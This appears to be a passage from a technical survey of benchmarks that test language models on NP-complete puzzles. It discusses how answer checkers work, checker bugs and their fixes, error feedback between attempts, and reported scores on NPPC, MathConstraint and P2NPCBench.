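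Some instances do have a short proof that an answer is optimal. If the generator builds the distances from city numbers, as described earlier, those numbers prove that the hidden tour is the shortest. For problems in P, a program can compute the best value directly. Srivastava and colleagues do this for matrix-chain multiplication, where the goal is to multiply a row of matrices in the order that takes the fewest scalar multiplications. Dynamic programming finds this minimum by working up from short stretches of the row to longer ones.

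An evaluator can also run an exact solver while the instances are small. For example, Concorde could find the shortest tour at any of NPPC's published levels, which have at most 40 cities. Exact solving would eventually take too long if the evaluator kept enlarging the instances.

NPPC sets a limit, so the checker doesn't have to determine whether an answer is optimal. The model has to find a tour within a given length, pack items into a given number of bins, or build a common superstring no longer than a given length. The checker can then verify any correct answer quickly. However, a tour one unit over the limit scores the same as a random list of cities, and a tour well under it earns no extra credit.

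For instances that may have no solution, Pati and colleagues rely on the solver's result. Some SAT solvers can write a proof that a formula has no solution, which a small separate program can check. This removes the need to trust the solver, but not the need to trust the translation of the problem into a formula. The proof may also be far longer than the formula.

A model can be right by luck about whether a puzzle has a solution, because it doesn't have to prove its verdict. On *MathConstraint*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without tools stated correctly whether a solution existed for 72.0% of the 329 puzzles, but only 18.5% of its answers passed when the checker also tested the solutions it gave. For the other 53.5% of the puzzles, it correctly said that a solution existed but gave one that broke a constraint.

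A short instance can also have a very long solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Srivastava and colleagues include it in the suite they describe as NP-complete. But n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the list of moves is not a short certificate. A program can check each move quickly, but 20 disks require more than a million moves.

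### Scoring by quality

Li and colleagues criticise NPPC's pass-or-fail scoring as too coarse for training, where a model learns more from being told that one valid tour is better than another. *NP-Engine* therefore compares the model's solution with one found by a heuristic, a fast program that looks for good solutions without guaranteeing the best. The score is

- the model's value divided by the heuristic's, if larger is better
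- the heuristic's value divided by the model's, if smaller is better
- 0, if the answer breaks a constraint.

The next table scores two heuristics on the four-city example, whose three tours have lengths 10, 12 and 14. One heuristic found the shortest tour, and the other stopped at the tour of length 12. The table compares their results under a pass-or-fail limit of 11 with their ratio scores.

| Length of the model's tour | Limit of 11 | Ratio, heuristic found 10 | Ratio, heuristic found 12 |
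|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | accept | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 12 | reject | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 14 | reject | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Li and colleagues say the score ranges from 0 to 1, but a model that beats the heuristic scores more than 1. Two of their worked examples have reference answers that are not optimal. In one, the task is to cover the numbers 0 to 5 with as few of the listed sets as possible. They give {0, 1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 5} as a minimum, but the first two sets are enough. In the other, a knapsack can hold a weight of 20, and they give a selection worth 25 as optimal. Swapping the item of weight 3 and value 4 for the one of weight 4 and value 5 makes it worth 26. With these references, the best answers would score 1.5 and 1.04.

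Planted solutions can also be poor references, because a better solution may exist. For graph colouring, Li and colleagues hide a colouring, add random edges between nodes of different colours, and write that the hidden colouring stays optimal. But at their easiest level, a graph can have 8 nodes, four hidden colours and about 20% of the possible edges, which is 5 or 6 edges. A graph that needs four colours has at least 6 edges, and if it has exactly 6, they must connect every pair among just four nodes, so three colours will nearly always be enough.

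A ratio also needs a lower reference point, because a careless but valid answer may get a respectable score. One *NP-Engine* task is to split a graph's nodes into two equal halves so that the edges between the halves have the smallest possible total weight. Any equal split is valid. OpenAI's o3, the older GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B gave a valid split every time, with average ratios of 51.4%, 53.0% and 51.7%. Such different models are unlikely to be equally good at the task, so an arbitrary split probably scores about 50%. DeepSeek-V3.1, run as a reasoning model, averaged 77.1%. The evaluator could measure the lower reference point directly by scoring random splits.

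### Faults in checkers

A checker that skips a test may accept an answer that isn't a solution. Suppose a subset-sum checker adds up the numbers in the answer without testing whether the model used any of them twice. For the list 14, 23, 31, 42 and 57 and the target 102, it would accept 14 + 23 + 23 + 42.

A checker can also accept a wrong answer because of how its programming language works. In Python, position −1 means the last entry of a list. If cities A to D are numbered 0 to 3, the answer 3, −1, 0, 1 contains four different numbers and has a length of 9, within the limit of 11, but it visits D twice and never visits C. NPPC's checkers test for numbers that are too low as well as too high. Python also treats any non-empty text as true, including the word "false", so a 3-SAT checker must confirm that it has received truth values, not text.

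Checkers can also reject valid answers, often because of unstated conventions. *NP-Engine* requires a tour to end with its starting city, while NPPC requires each city to be listed exactly once, so a tour written correctly for one fails in the other. NPPC's checker for Hamiltonian cycles, however, requires the route to return to its start. The solved example in each prompt shows the model which convention to follow. A checker could accept both forms by removing a repeated final city before testing the tour.

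Rounding can cause the same fault. If three cities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 apart, adding the distances in that order gives slightly more than 0.6 in most programming languages, but adding them in reverse gives exactly 0.6. With a limit of 0.6, the checker would accept the tour in one direction and reject it in the other. NPPC avoids this because its distances are whole numbers.

Solver-based checks can reject correct answers too. Some of the graph encodings in *MathConstraint* allow only one of the many equivalent ways to number a graph's nodes, which reduces the solver's work. Testing an answer directly against such an encoding would reject a correct graph whose nodes are numbered differently. Pati and colleagues avoid this by treating graphs that differ only in numbering as the same answer.

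A checker can also run without errors but test a different problem from the one in the prompt. NPPC's maximum leaf spanning tree problem asks for a tree that connects all the nodes of a graph and has at least k nodes with only one edge. Answers give the tree with a root. If the tree is the path A–B–C with A as its root, both A and C have one edge, but a checker that counted nodes without children would count only C.

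Yang and colleagues' paper defines 3-SAT with "and" where "or" belongs, which would cause a mismatch of this kind if the prompts used the same wording. The checker itself seems to use "or", since DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% at level 2, which has 15 variables and 15 clauses. If the checker used "and", every literal in every clause would have to be true, so no variable could appear both with and without "not". By a rough calculation, fewer than one random formula in a million would meet that condition.

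If the prompt defines 3-SAT incorrectly, a model that takes the wording literally would lose points, while one that recognises the problem by name and ignores the wording might not. The test would then reward familiarity with the problem over careful reading.

Evaluators can catch many of these faults before they test any model. The simplest test is to run the checker on every instance's planted solution, which it should always accept. For tours, it should also accept the planted tour reversed or started at a different city. Li and colleagues validated their checkers by hand, but on small instances a program can try every possible answer and compare the checker's results with those of a second, independently written checker. For the running 3-SAT formula, both should accept exactly six of the sixteen assignments.

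## How can a checker report why an answer fails?

A checker rejects an answer when it finds a requirement the answer breaks, so it can report that requirement with almost no extra computation. In the running 3-SAT example, suppose a model sets all four variables to true. The first four clauses are then true, but the fifth, (not x1 or not x3 or not x4), is false. The 3-SAT checker given earlier already finds this clause before it rejects the answer, so it only has to return the clause's number as well.

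Some reasons are less specific than a false clause. In the four-city example with a limit of 11, the tour A–C–B–D–A has length 14. The checker can report that it is 3 too long, but no single leg is at fault. When a check uses a solver, as in *MathConstraint*, the solver reports only that the answer contradicts the constraints, and the evaluator has to query it separately to find which constraints conflict.

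### NPPC's error codes

In NPPC, verify_solution returns a reason with each rejection. Yang and colleagues distinguish errors that can occur in any problem from errors specific to one problem. There are two general errors. A "JSON ERROR" means that the response contains no JSON or that the program can't parse it, and a "VERIFICATION ERROR" means that the extracted answer has the wrong format. The specific errors for the three example problems are:

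| Code | 3-SAT | Vertex cover | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERROR 1 | the number of values differs from the number of variables | wrong format | the number of cities listed differs from the number in the instance |
| ERROR 2 | some clauses are false | the cover is empty | a city number is too high or too low |
| ERROR 3 | – | a node number is too high or too low | some city does not appear exactly once |
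| ERROR 4 | – | the cover has too many nodes | the tour exceeds the length limit |
| ERROR 5 | – | the cover misses some edges | – |

A separate error code for empty covers is useful because a model that returns an empty list has probably failed in a different way from one that misses a single edge. Without that code, the checker would still reject an empty cover with ERROR 5, since the cover misses every edge.

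Graph 3-colouring has only one code, for an edge whose two ends have the same colour. A checker that tested only for this would accept an answer that gave every node a different colour, so it also has to confirm that the answer uses only three colours. The paper doesn't list a specific code for that.

How an error code is described matters if a model will read the description. For the travelling salesman problem, NPPC uses "tour length" to mean the number of cities in its description of ERROR 1 and the distance in its description of ERROR 4. This does no harm in a table of error counts, but a model that received the ERROR 1 message might look for a shorter route instead of correcting the number of cities.

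### The order of the tests

An answer can break several requirements at once, and a checker that stops at the first failure reports only one of them. Suppose a vertex cover instance allows 20 nodes, and a model lists 21 nodes that leave one edge uncovered. If the checker tests the size first, it reports a cover that is too large. If it tests the edges first, it reports an uncovered edge. Two evaluators could therefore publish different counts for each type of error from the same responses.

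A checker has to run some tests before others. It must confirm that a city exists before it looks up distances to it, and it can't compute the length of a tour from text that isn't a list. Most checkers therefore test the format first, then the range of the numbers, and finally the constraints of the puzzle. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) uses the same order in a system that sends a model's plans through a series of checking programs. The format check runs first, and another component combines the errors found into a single message to the model.

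Because of this order, a failure on an early test hides failures on later ones. If a model lists 79 values for 80 variables, NPPC's 3-SAT codes record only the wrong length, whether the 79 values were nearly right or random. A checker can avoid this by running every test that still makes sense and returning all the failures.

### How much information a reason carries

A checker can return anything from a pass/fail verdict to a full list of broken constraints. The next table shows what a checker could report about two wrong answers to the vertex cover example, which has the edges A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D and allows a cover of at most two nodes.

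| Type of report | Answer {A, B} | Answer {D} |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | wrong | wrong |
| Code | the cover misses some edges | the cover misses some edges |
| Count | misses 1 edge of 4 | misses 3 edges of 4 |
| First broken constraint | C–D | A–B |
| All broken constraints | C–D | A–B, A–C, B–C |

The reasons Yang and colleagues list are codes for the type of requirement that failed, such as "some clauses are not satisfied". They don't identify which clauses are false or how many. The codes are enough for counting types of failure across thousands of responses. For more detail, an evaluator can count or list the false clauses later without running the model again, because NPPC stores each instance with the extracted answer.

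The number of broken constraints doesn't measure how close an answer is to a solution. In the deceptive 3-SAT formulas described earlier, an assignment often satisfies more clauses as it moves away from the hidden solution, so a model that tried to reduce the number of broken clauses would often move in the wrong direction. Finer scores may also add little in training. In *NPG-Muse* (2025), a fine-grained reward led to 51.1% average accuracy on NP-hard graph problems, compared with 49.2% for a pass-or-fail reward.

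Naming the violated constraint narrows down which variables the model could change to fix its answer. In the running example, clause 5 becomes true if x1, x3 or x4 becomes false, so naming it reduces the choice from four variables to three. The model still has to check the other clauses, because changing x1 solves the formula, but changing x3 makes clause 4 false and changing x4 makes clause 2 false.

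A model could work out all of this information from the prompt by evaluating the clauses itself. But the checker evaluates them without mistakes, and over many rounds this makes the puzzle much easier. For example, a program could start with a random assignment and, in each round, change one randomly chosen variable in the clause the checker has named. At NPPC's hardest level, a random assignment makes about 10 of the 80 clauses false. Each change repairs the named clause and breaks about 0.4 others on average, so by a rough calculation the program needs about 15 rounds. If the checker returned only "wrong", a program that guessed at random would need about 40,000 tries.

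A procedure that never reads the whole formula could therefore score high if the evaluator names false clauses for many rounds. None of the models Yang and colleagues tested solved more than about 13% of these formulas in a single attempt, so scores with and without this kind of feedback aren't comparable.

The reason should also refer to the instance's constraints, never to the planted solution. A checker that reports "x3 is wrong" because x3 differs from the planted solution reveals that solution one variable at a time. The report could also be false, since many formulas have other solutions in which x3 has the opposite value.

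### What NPPC's error counts showed

QwQ-32B's success rate on 3-SAT fell from 100% with 15 variables to 0% with 30. Most of its failures were JSON errors, mainly because it ran into the 7,500-token limit, so in most failed cases there was no assignment to check. An evaluator who saw only the success rates could not tell these failures from wrong assignments.

For GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the errors specific to 3-SAT became more common at higher levels. The program could read these answers, but they had the wrong number of values or made some clauses false. Yang and colleagues discuss the two error codes together, although the errors suggest different weaknesses. A list of the wrong length is a copying or counting mistake, while a false clause means that the model didn't find a solution or didn't check its answer properly.

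Failure counts are less reliable at easy levels. NPPC tests each model on 90 instances per level, so a model that solves 97% of them leaves only about three failures to classify.

An error code identifies what went wrong with a response, but not always why. A JSON error can occur because the response stopped at the token limit, because it finished in the wrong format, or because the model never reached a final answer. Yang and colleagues set a strict limit of 7,500 tokens, but only for the two models they ran on their own machines. DeepSeek-R1, which they used through an online service, exceeded 7,500 tokens even on the 3-SAT formulas it solved, so it would have failed on many of them under the same limit.

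Still, the length limit was probably not QwQ-32B's main problem, since retesting with a higher limit brought no significant improvement. Some responses repeated the same text until they reached the limit, which a higher limit would not prevent.

NPPC stores the full responses and their token counts, so anyone with those records could separate JSON errors in responses that reached the token limit from JSON errors in finished responses.

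### Using reasons to find faults in the checker

Reasons also help evaluators find mistakes in their own programs. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) audited 30 checkers for writing instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter, and found discrepancies in 5,733 of 55,962 reported failures, or 10.2%. About 65% of the discrepancies came from notes that models added to their answers. A model might write a text without the letter j and then break the rule by adding a note that it had avoided the letter "j". Such notes caused 78% of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on this type of instruction. Another 16% of the discrepancies came from formatting symbols, such as the "#" before a heading, which a checker mistook for the first letter of the text.

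A checker that reads only an extracted list of values avoids both faults. But the audit shows that the reported reason applies to what the program read, which may differ from the model's actual answer. Reading a few responses for each error code, especially codes that appear often for strong models, is an easy way to find these mismatches.

Sometimes every answer to a question fails for the same reason. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of models that write formal proofs, includes thirty problems written in a notation that its proof checker no longer accepts. Every attempt on them failed, as any answer to the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles must. The study reports that its conclusions about a single retry still hold when these problems are excluded. A checker that reports only pass or fail would make such problems look hard, but a parsing error on every attempt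 suggests that the question itself is faulty.

### Sending the reason back to the model

If a checker can explain a failure, an evaluator can send the explanation to the model and ask for another answer. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested whether the explanation helps. They used GPT-4, then a leading model, on 100 instances of each of four tasks:

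- Game of 24, where the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24
- graph colouring, on small graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges
- Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks
- Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same kind of puzzles with the names disguised.

Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds to answer each question, showing it all its earlier answers and the feedback on them after each failed attempt. In one version, GPT-4 judged its own answers. In three others, a reliable program checked them and returned only "wrong", the first error, or every error, depending on the version. For graph colouring, an error message named two nodes that shared an edge and a colour. The researchers also tried repeating the original question, without the history or feedback, until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

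| Task | One attempt | Own critique | "Wrong" | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

When GPT-4 checked its own colourings, it rejected 113 of 118 correct ones, often citing edges that the graph didn't have. As a result, it replaced correct answers with worse ones.

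With a reliable checker, the success rate on graph colouring more than doubled, but the detail of the feedback made no measurable difference. With 100 graphs, chance can easily produce a difference of 7 points, so success rates of 38%, 37% and 34% are effectively equal. Fresh attempts did as well as any kind of feedback and used fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with every round. Most of the gain came from more guesses and a checker that could identify a correct one.

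Extra guesses have limits too. If GPT-4 had had a 16% chance of colouring each graph correctly, 15 fresh attempts would have solved about 93% of them. They solved 40%, so GPT-4 must have had almost no chance on many of the graphs.

In Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, well above the 68% for 15 fresh attempts. Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that the level of feedback often doesn't matter is therefore too strong for this domain. The detail helped because GPT-4 could apparently use a message about an impossible move to repair its plan. The gain disappeared in Mystery Blocksworld, where the messages had the same form but used disguised names.

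The colouring messages contained useful information that GPT-4 didn't use. On graphs this small, even a simple program can make progress by recolouring one end of each edge the checker reports. A test with feedback therefore measures two abilities, finding a solution and using a correction, and a model can have only one of them.

### Later experiments with feedback

More recent work has found that the value of a detailed reason depends on whether the model could have worked it out alone. *Seq@K* (2026) compares five independent attempts with five sequential attempts that include feedback after each failure. On two coding benchmarks, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its program had failed raised its success rate by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts. *Seq@K* attributes this gain to the model's ability to reason about why the code failed. The same feedback changed the success rates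 of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points.

The result was different on a benchmark that uses a grading rubric the model can't see. Models that were told "wrong" or given a critique written without the rubric fixed about as many unmet criteria as they did by starting again. They fixed many more when the critique was written with the rubric, which contained information they couldn't derive from the question. NP-complete puzzles are closer to the coding case, because the instance states every constraint. A model that can check its own answer needs little from the checker, so a detailed reason should help most when a model is bad at finding errors but good at fixing them.

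In *VerifiAgent* (2025), the feedback ranged from the word "Incorrect" to a description of the error with a suggested correction. When models edited their earlier responses, more detailed feedback helped on mathematics, but simpler feedback worked better on logic and commonsense questions. Editing also worked less well than using the feedback as a precaution, which suggests that models have trouble correcting a wrong answer they have already written.

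*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined this difficulty in small models that call software tools. After seeing a failed call and its error message, all six models became more likely to write exactly the same call again. The logarithm of the call's probability rose by 17.38 on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 35 million. The factor can be this large because any one exact string has a tiny probability to begin with. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the transcript. The error message made repetition slightly more likely on one benchmark and slightly less likely on another.

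The same mechanism could affect a puzzle test that shows the model its earlier wrong assignments. It would also explain why fresh attempts did so well for GPT-4, although Stechly and colleagues didn't test this. An evaluator could test it by sending the model the constraint the checker named without the failed answer.

Gains from feedback are hard to interpret unless the experiment includes a plain retry. On *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark in which models construct mathematical objects with given properties, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 60.54% with feedback only on whether its answer could be parsed, and 66.94% with detailed feedback from the benchmark's checkers. Some of this gain may come from learning that the answer was wrong and trying again, since the comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of learning why it was wrong.

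*FMC* (2025) did include retries without error messages. It asked a model to translate competition problems into a formal language, and the model retried problems that failed a check, either with or without the error message. With messages from the formal checker, 4 problems passed on the second attempt, compared with 3 without them. These numbers are too small to show a difference. Messages from a separate consistency check helped considerably, and overall accuracy rose by 10.52%.

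Other experiments use stricter controls. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) has models solve sliding-tile puzzles and gives them up to three more attempts from the furthest valid position they reached. One group gets no feedback, so any improvement it shows must come from chance and the extra attempts. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* replaces the error message with one from a different problem. If the wrong message helps as much as the right one, the improvement can't come from the message's content.

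*ICPC-Eval* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Refine@K, a score for models given up to K attempts to repair a program using the results of running it. On 118 programming contest problems, strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often needed several rounds to reach their best results. For NP-complete puzzles, an evaluator could report a similar score next to the success rate for K fresh attempts on the same instances, so that readers can see how much of the improvement comes from the feedback rather than the extra attempts.

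## How have language models scored on these instances?

The strongest models of early 2025 solved nearly all of NPPC's smallest instances and few of its largest. Newer models have been tested on harder sets, but the best still failed about a third of the puzzles when they could not run code. Some failures have little to do with reasoning, because a response can hit its length limit or be in a format the checker cannot read.

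### NPPC's ten models

Yang and colleagues tested ten models on the twelve core problems, with ten levels per problem and 90 new instances per level. Five of the models reason at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, and the smaller open-weight models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. The other five are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the December 2024 and March 2025 versions of DeepSeek-V3. With 90 instances, chance can move a score by up to ten points in either direction.

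The table gives the percentage of 3-SAT formulas that six of the models solved. Each formula has as many clauses as variables.

| Variables | 5 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 91 | 83 | 64 | 23 | 13 |
| o3-mini | 93 | 72 | 82 | 71 | 60 | 30 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 62 | 36 | 19 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 92 | 92 | 67 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
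| GPT-4o | 94 | 43 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 94 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models differ mainly in the size at which they start to fail. At 30 variables, GPT-4o solved 9% of the formulas and DeepSeek-R1 solved 97%. DeepSeek-R1's score then fell from 83% at 50 variables to 23% at 70. A SAT solver handles all of these formulas easily, so the decline reflects how models work through a long list more than the difficulty of 3-SAT.

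Yang and colleagues write that NPPC reduces advanced models' scores to below 10%, but their tables show at least one model scoring 10% or more on eight of the twelve problems. At level 10, o3-mini solved 29% of the instances of 3-colouring, 28% of bin packing, 22% of Hamiltonian cycle, 20% of 3-dimensional matching and 18% of minimum sum of squares. The four problems on which every model scored below 10% were vertex cover, travelling salesman, bandwidth and maximum leaf spanning tree.

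The largest exception is shortest common superstring, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 74% at level 10 and no other model solved more than 13%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to Claude handling the very long prompts better. Its score was also uneven across levels, dropping to 51% at level 4 and rising back to 88% at level 8.

The ranking reverses on equations of the form ax² + by = c, which involve almost no reading or copying. Claude solved none of these from level 6 upwards, while o3-mini solved 66% at level 6 and 13% at level 10. On superstrings, o3-mini solved none at levels 9 and 10. An average over problems does not show that Claude does better on long lists and o3-mini on long searches.

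### Failures on puzzles that any answer solves

Some failures at the easy levels can't come from difficulty. The bandwidth problem asks for an ordering of a graph's nodes on a line that keeps joined nodes within a set number of places of each other. At level 1 the graph has three nodes and the limit is two places, which no two positions can exceed, so every ordering is correct. Yet o1-mini failed 26% of these instances and o3-mini 20%. Their failed responses must have lacked a readable list of the three nodes.

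The same fault may lower the two models' scores elsewhere. o3-mini scored 63% on the easiest 3-dimensional matching instances and 86% on the next level, which has twice as many elements. On travelling salesman puzzles with five cities, o3-mini scored 79% and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 93%.

It is also odd that strong and weak models did about equally well on the harder bandwidth levels. With six nodes and a limit of two places, DeepSeek-R1 solved 59% of instances and GPT-4o solved 60%. With eight nodes, no model solved more than 8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the problem was unfamiliar to all the models.

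An ambiguous answer format would produce the same pattern. The paper defines a solution as a function that gives each node a position, but its error message describes a list of the nodes in order. If nodes A, B and C are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the order C, A, B is 2, 0, 1 as a list of nodes and 1, 2, 0 as a list of positions. A model that picked the wrong convention would often pass on small graphs and rarely on larger ones. An evaluator could test for this by rechecking the failed answers with the lists read the other way.

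### Tokens and cost

The eight models that Yang and colleagues ran through online services differed more in response length than in score. The next table shows each model's total output divided by the 10,800 instances, and its score averaged over all twelve problems and ten levels.

| Model | Average score | Output tokens per instance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 8,900 | about $233 |
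| o3-mini | 51% | 10,300 | $522 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 1,000 | $269 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 43% | 2,900 | about $45 |
| o1-mini | 34% | 3,300 | $189 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 33% | 1,500 | about $27 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 720 | $155 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 870 | $10 |

Claude scored within two points of o3-mini while producing a tenth as much output. Per solved instance, o3-mini cost about 9.5 cents, Claude about 5 and DeepSeek-R1 about 3.5. GPT-4o cost less than Claude in total but slightly more per solved instance, at about 6 cents.

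Long responses helped on 3-SAT, where DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini increased their output fastest as the formulas grew. Some responses from the o-series models exceeded 40,000 tokens, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed below 2,000 at every level. The two models run on local machines usually used more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones, because they kept generating until they reached their token limit.

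Claude and DeepSeek-R1 wrote more as difficulty increased, but less again on the hardest levels. Yang and colleagues interpret this drop as a breakdown of reasoning. They also counted what they call "aha moments", when DeepSeek-R1 interrupts itself with a word such as "wait", and found a similar pattern.

### What DeepSeek-R1 wrote when it failed

DeepSeek-R1 makes its working public, so Yang and colleagues could read its failed attempts. They describe four recurring faults.

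After its first answer fails, the model stops deducing and makes one assumption after another. In one vertex cover attempt, it proposed 20 nodes, tried a list of 22, rejected that list as too long, and then proposed another 20. The last list contains the same nodes as the first in a slightly different order, and the excerpt contains no remark about the repetition. Such attempts tend to end in a placeholder or a guess.

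The model counted a list of 80 items by hand, numbering them one at a time, which is slow and error-prone. In another attempt, it found a sound rule for forcing nodes into a vertex cover, but wrote that checking each edge "would be time-consuming" and looked for a shortcut. The graph had at most 590 edges, so the check would have fit within the model's usual output length.

DeepSeek-R1's output repeatedly listed the 20 nodes of the cover in the prompt's solved example and raised the possibility that the new graph had a similar cover. If the generator draws each cover at random, the example shows the answer format but gives no information about the new graph.

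**Repetition.** The model makes the same observation again and again without acting on it, as in the attempt that kept returning to node 8.

Other models failed differently. Claude's failed responses are much shorter. In them, Claude outlines a method, estimates where it should calculate, and writes that the result is correct. In one, it chose 11 well-connected nodes and wrote that they touched every edge, without checking the edges. QwQ-32B sometimes repeated "Final Answer" with the same solution until it ran out of tokens. On one 3-SAT formula, it guessed and added that an exact answer would need a SAT solver.

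Yang and colleagues chose these excerpts as illustrations and don't report how often each fault occurs. The faults also overlap, because a model that avoids a calculation usually has to assume its result.

### Newer models on puzzles labelled by a solver

NPPC's scores are for models from late 2024 and early 2025. Srivastava and colleagues tested a wider range on *BeyondBench*, running three evaluations of 101 models, 85 of them open-source, with sizes from 0.5 to 141 billion parameters. Its hard suite has ten tasks, including Sudoku, graph colouring, logic grids and small satisfiability formulas. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.2% on it, Qwen2.5-72B 33.4% and Llama 3.3 70B 27.2%. The suite mixes NP-complete problems with others, such as the Tower of Hanoi, so these averages don't measure performance on NP-complete problems alone.

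Pati and colleagues tested twelve models from late 2024 to spring 2026 on *MathConstraint*. Each model attempted each of the 329 puzzles in the main set once, without tools. Always answering "no solution" would score 30.7%. The next table covers ten of the models. Its last column counts the failures that Pati and colleagues label "length", which appear to be responses that reached the output limit.

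| Model | All puzzles | Solvable | Unsolvable | Output tokens per puzzle | "Length" failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 62% | 77% | 9,119 | 55 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 43% | 93% | 20,991 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 46% | 64% | 11,504 | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4% | 43% | 56% | 51,783 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 45% | 38% | 16,732 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 40% | 38% | 22,586 | 135 |
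| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 15% | 95% | 504 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9% | 36% | 36% | 24,743 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 19% | 17% | 4,259 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 1% | 25% | 1,276 | 4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B each got 130 puzzles right, but they failed in different ways that the total score doesn't show. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote about 22,600 tokens per puzzle, and two-thirds of its failures were "length" failures, in which it ran out of tokens. GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 500 tokens per puzzle and mostly answered that no solution existed. It must have given that answer to at least 167 of the 228 solvable puzzles.

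The comparison between models is also uneven. Pati and colleagues set an output limit of 16,384 tokens for every model, but Qwen3.6-Plus averaged more than three times that and had only one "length" failure, so the limit evidently didn't constrain every model equally. Most of the models ran at their highest reasoning setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended reasoning. Pati and colleagues also included a puzzle only if a leading model had failed it. They used six of the twelve models for this selection, including GPT-5.5 and both Claude models, which lowers those models' scores relative to the other six.

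On the easier set of 266 puzzles, which has no such rule, the same six models scored between 72.6% and 87.6%. Models did worse on puzzles that fix part of the answer in advance. GPT-5.5 solved 76% of these, compared with 95% of the other solvable puzzles. Fixed values rule out some solutions, so a model may not be able to use a standard construction. The two groups may also contain different types of puzzle, which could explain some of the gap.

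The solver's median time rose from 0.20 seconds on the easier set to 2.52 seconds on the main set, and the models' scores fell. Within the main set, however, solving time was a poor predictor of whether a model would solve a puzzle. The correlation between the logarithm of solving time and the models' accuracy was only −0.15, though the admission rule probably weakened it by removing the puzzles that all the leading models had solved.

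### Writing a program instead of a solution

In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a program for a general problem instead of solving one instance. For each problem in their benchmark, P2NPCBench, the model writes a Python program without running it, and the evaluator then runs the program on a set of test cases. The answer counts as correct only if the program passes every case within the time limit. For some problems a checker accepts any valid solution, while for optimisation problems the output must match the reference answer exactly.

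The benchmark has twelve problem families, each pairing an NP-complete problem with a close relative in P. For example, it pairs 3-colouring with 2-colouring, 3-SAT with 2-SAT, and job-shop scheduling with scheduling on two machines that every job visits in the same order. In 2-colouring, the colour of one node determines the colours of its neighbours, then of theirs, so a program never has to search. With a third colour, each neighbour could have either of two colours, so this method no longer works.

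Sayeedi and colleagues had a language model rewrite each problem statement as a story, so that models would not recognise textbook problems. The model kept rewriting a statement until a panel of four other models failed or ten rounds had passed, and automatic tests checked that the answer and the complexity class stayed the same. Twelve models then wrote one program for each of the 2,114 resulting statements.

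| Model | NP-complete statements | Statements in P |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.6% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39.5% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.2% | 75.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 16.4% |
| Average of all twelve | 35.4% | 63.8% |

Every model did worse on average on the NP-complete versions than on the easy ones, and the same was true for 137 of the 144 combinations of model and family. Kimi K3, which had no part in the rewriting, scored 37% on the NP-complete versions and 87% on the easy ones. The gap nearly disappears in 3-dimensional matching, where models did fairly well on both versions, and in edge colouring, where they did badly on both because the fast algorithm for the easy version is itself hard to write.

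Familiar wording accounts for part of the gap between NP-complete problems and problems in P. On the original statements, the models averaged 61.4% on NP-complete problems and 86.0% on problems in P. On the last rewritten versions they averaged 41.9% and 56.4%, so the gap shrank from 24.6 to 14.5 points. The textbook wording apparently helped the models more on the problems in P.

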